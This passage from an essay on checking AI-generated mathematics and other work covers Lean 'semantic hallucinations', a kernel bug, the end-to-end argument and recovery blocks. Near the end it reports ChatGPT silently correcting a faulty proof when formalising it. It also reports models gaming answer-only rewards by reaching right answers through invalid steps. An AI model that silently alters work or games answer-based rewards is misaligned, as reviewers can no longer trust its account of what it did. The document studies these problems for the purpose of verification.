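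*Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formal statement that passes the checker but has the wrong meaning. It lists five patterns, including wrong definitions, extra assumptions and a substituted goal. In *AI4SLT* (2026), three wrong statements survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples to the statements. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it.

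This review is harder when a statement depends on many definitions. The Riemann hypothesis needs only definitions that Mathlib already contains. According to Xena, a recent formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked them all. The post also reports that the Lean code released with about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems did not contain a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed might assume so.

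*AIProver* (2026) describes a way to look for such mismatches. After the Lean code compiles, a model goes through the original theorem clause by clause and identifies the part of the formal statement that expresses each one. It then looks for anything in the formal statement that the original doesn't require. This post hoc check is less reliable than Lean's almost infallible check of the steps, because the model can make mistakes.

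The kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that two unrelated bugs led both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of an independent checker to accept it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one response, a new checker with a proof that it is consistent if set theory is. That proof does not cover the software that compiles and runs the checker, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

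### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) reached a similar conclusion about networks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Their example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them to B, and B writes the file to its disk. A faulty disk, a bug in the copying software, a memory error, a lost packet or a crash could damage the copy.

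They propose a single check at the end. Computer A stores a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After B writes the file, it reads the copy back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers differ, the program tries again. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the threats, so the program would still need this comparison. Intermediate checks cannot prove that the copy is correct, but they can reduce the number of retries.

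Errors went undetected on a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because transfers lacked the final check. The network verified packets on each hop between gateways, the computers that connected its parts, and programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. But the checks did not cover data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it handled. The errors damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

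Intermediate checks can still save a lot of work. Suppose a network loses one packet in 100 and a file has 1,000 packets. The whole file arrives intact with probability $0.99^{1000}$, so a program that checks only at the end and starts over each time would need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million packets. If the network resends each lost packet, about 1,010 packets are enough. Saltzer and colleagues point out that the receiving program could also check the file as it arrives and request only the damaged portions again, which is equivalent to an interleaved check.

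Applying the argument requires care in identifying the ends. A network can confirm that a message arrived, but the sender usually wants to know whether the recipient acted on it. Similarly, when an agent receives the message "payment submitted", the supplier may not have the money yet.

### Why early checks can still affect correctness

Copying a file is an unusually favourable case for the end-to-end argument because it can be repeated without harm and the original remains available for comparison. By contrast, an agent can't take back an email it has sent, and a chain of agents may discard the figure that would expose an error.

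Unlike a company report, the file program also has a nearly perfect final test. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts are wrong, and step checks would reduce this to 10. With a perfect final test, every accepted report is right either way, and the step checks only reduce the average number of drafts per accepted report from 1.25 to 1.11. But suppose the final test accepts every correct draft and half of the wrong ones. Without step checks, it accepts 80 correct drafts and 10 wrong ones, so 11% of accepted reports are wrong. With step checks, it accepts 90 correct drafts and 5 wrong ones, so 5% are wrong. The benefit may be smaller than this, because errors that get past the step checks may also be harder for the final test to find.

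Intermediate checks mainly save work when the final test is reliable, but they also affect correctness when it isn't. For the Riemann hypothesis, they provide nearly all the evidence because there is no practical way to test the conclusion on its own.

Saltzer and colleagues describe their argument as a guideline, not an absolute rule. In a live phone call, waiting for a damaged packet to be resent is worse than a moment of noise, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat something. Someone listening to a recorded message can't do that, so accuracy matters more than a short delay. The same distinction could apply to a chat with a model and a printed letter to shareholders.

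### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell's 1975 paper, reprinted as *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), proposed a design that combines the two kinds of check. Most fault-tolerance methods of the time dealt with hardware failures. Randell wanted programs to keep working despite mistakes in their own design, which a simple retry would repeat.

A recovery block contains an acceptance test and at least two routines for the same task. The system saves its state and runs the preferred routine. If the result passes the test, the program continues. If it fails, the system restores the saved state and runs an alternative. It reports an error only if every routine fails. According to *Software Fault Tolerant* (Alsarraj, 2025), many versions also include a timer in case a routine never finishes.

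Suppose a program sorts 10,000 orders by date, using a new, fast routine in preference to an older, slower one. An acceptance test checks that the dates are in order and that the list still contains 10,000 orders, which is quicker than sorting the list again. But if the new routine overwrites one order with a copy of its neighbour, the dates are still in order and the list is still the right length, so the test passes. To catch this error, the test would also have to check that every order number appears once.

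An alternative routine helps only if it succeeds on inputs where the preferred routine fails. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s, students working separately wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Asking the same language model to try again is probably an even weaker safeguard, so a different model or an ordinary program might be a better alternative.

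An acceptance test runs after its own block and before the next one starts, so it is post hoc for the block and interleaved for the program as a whole. Blocks can also contain smaller blocks. For the company report, an inner test could compare each paragraph's figures with the accounts, which would stop a wrong cost figure from producing a wrong profit. If a paragraph failed, a different model could rewrite it. An outer test could compare the complete report with the shareholder's question and a list of required items, such as debts and the previous year's profit, to find omissions that checking each paragraph separately would miss.

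### Correct answers from invalid steps

A final test can pass even though the reasoning is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example with the expression

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

The task is to prove that the polynomial $p(x)$ is never negative when $x$ is at least $-1$. A faulty proof factorises it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asserts that both factors are at least 0. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, from which the result follows. When asked to write the faulty proof in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without noting the change, and Lean accepted the new proof. The theorem is true, but the Lean check does not support the written argument.

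Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For one estimate in the written paper, the closest Lean result requires a stronger assumption and uses a different argument. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but readers have to check the written proof separately. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

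Invalid steps do little harm when someone needs only one answer that they can test directly, such as a route through a maze. They matter when someone will reuse the reasoning. The faulty factorisation gives $p(0) = -1$, but the true value is 1, so anyone who used it in another calculation would get a wrong result. Invalid steps also matter when the explanation is part of what the user needs, as in a proof for a textbook or a bank's reasons for refusing a loan.

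Developers who reward models only for correct final answers can also reinforce methods that will fail on other problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem in which a model must find the sum of two numbers. The numbers 9 and 20 add up to 29, as do 7 and 22, so a solution with the wrong pair would earn the full reward. In another solution, the model derived $x = -827$ from a wrong equation and then wrote the correct answer, 73, without explanation.

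In 2025, language models often reached correct answers to hard problems through flawed reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people examined 117 correct answers to competition problems and judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of them. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Automatic checks may not catch these flaws reliably, since those in *EngTrace* found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers.
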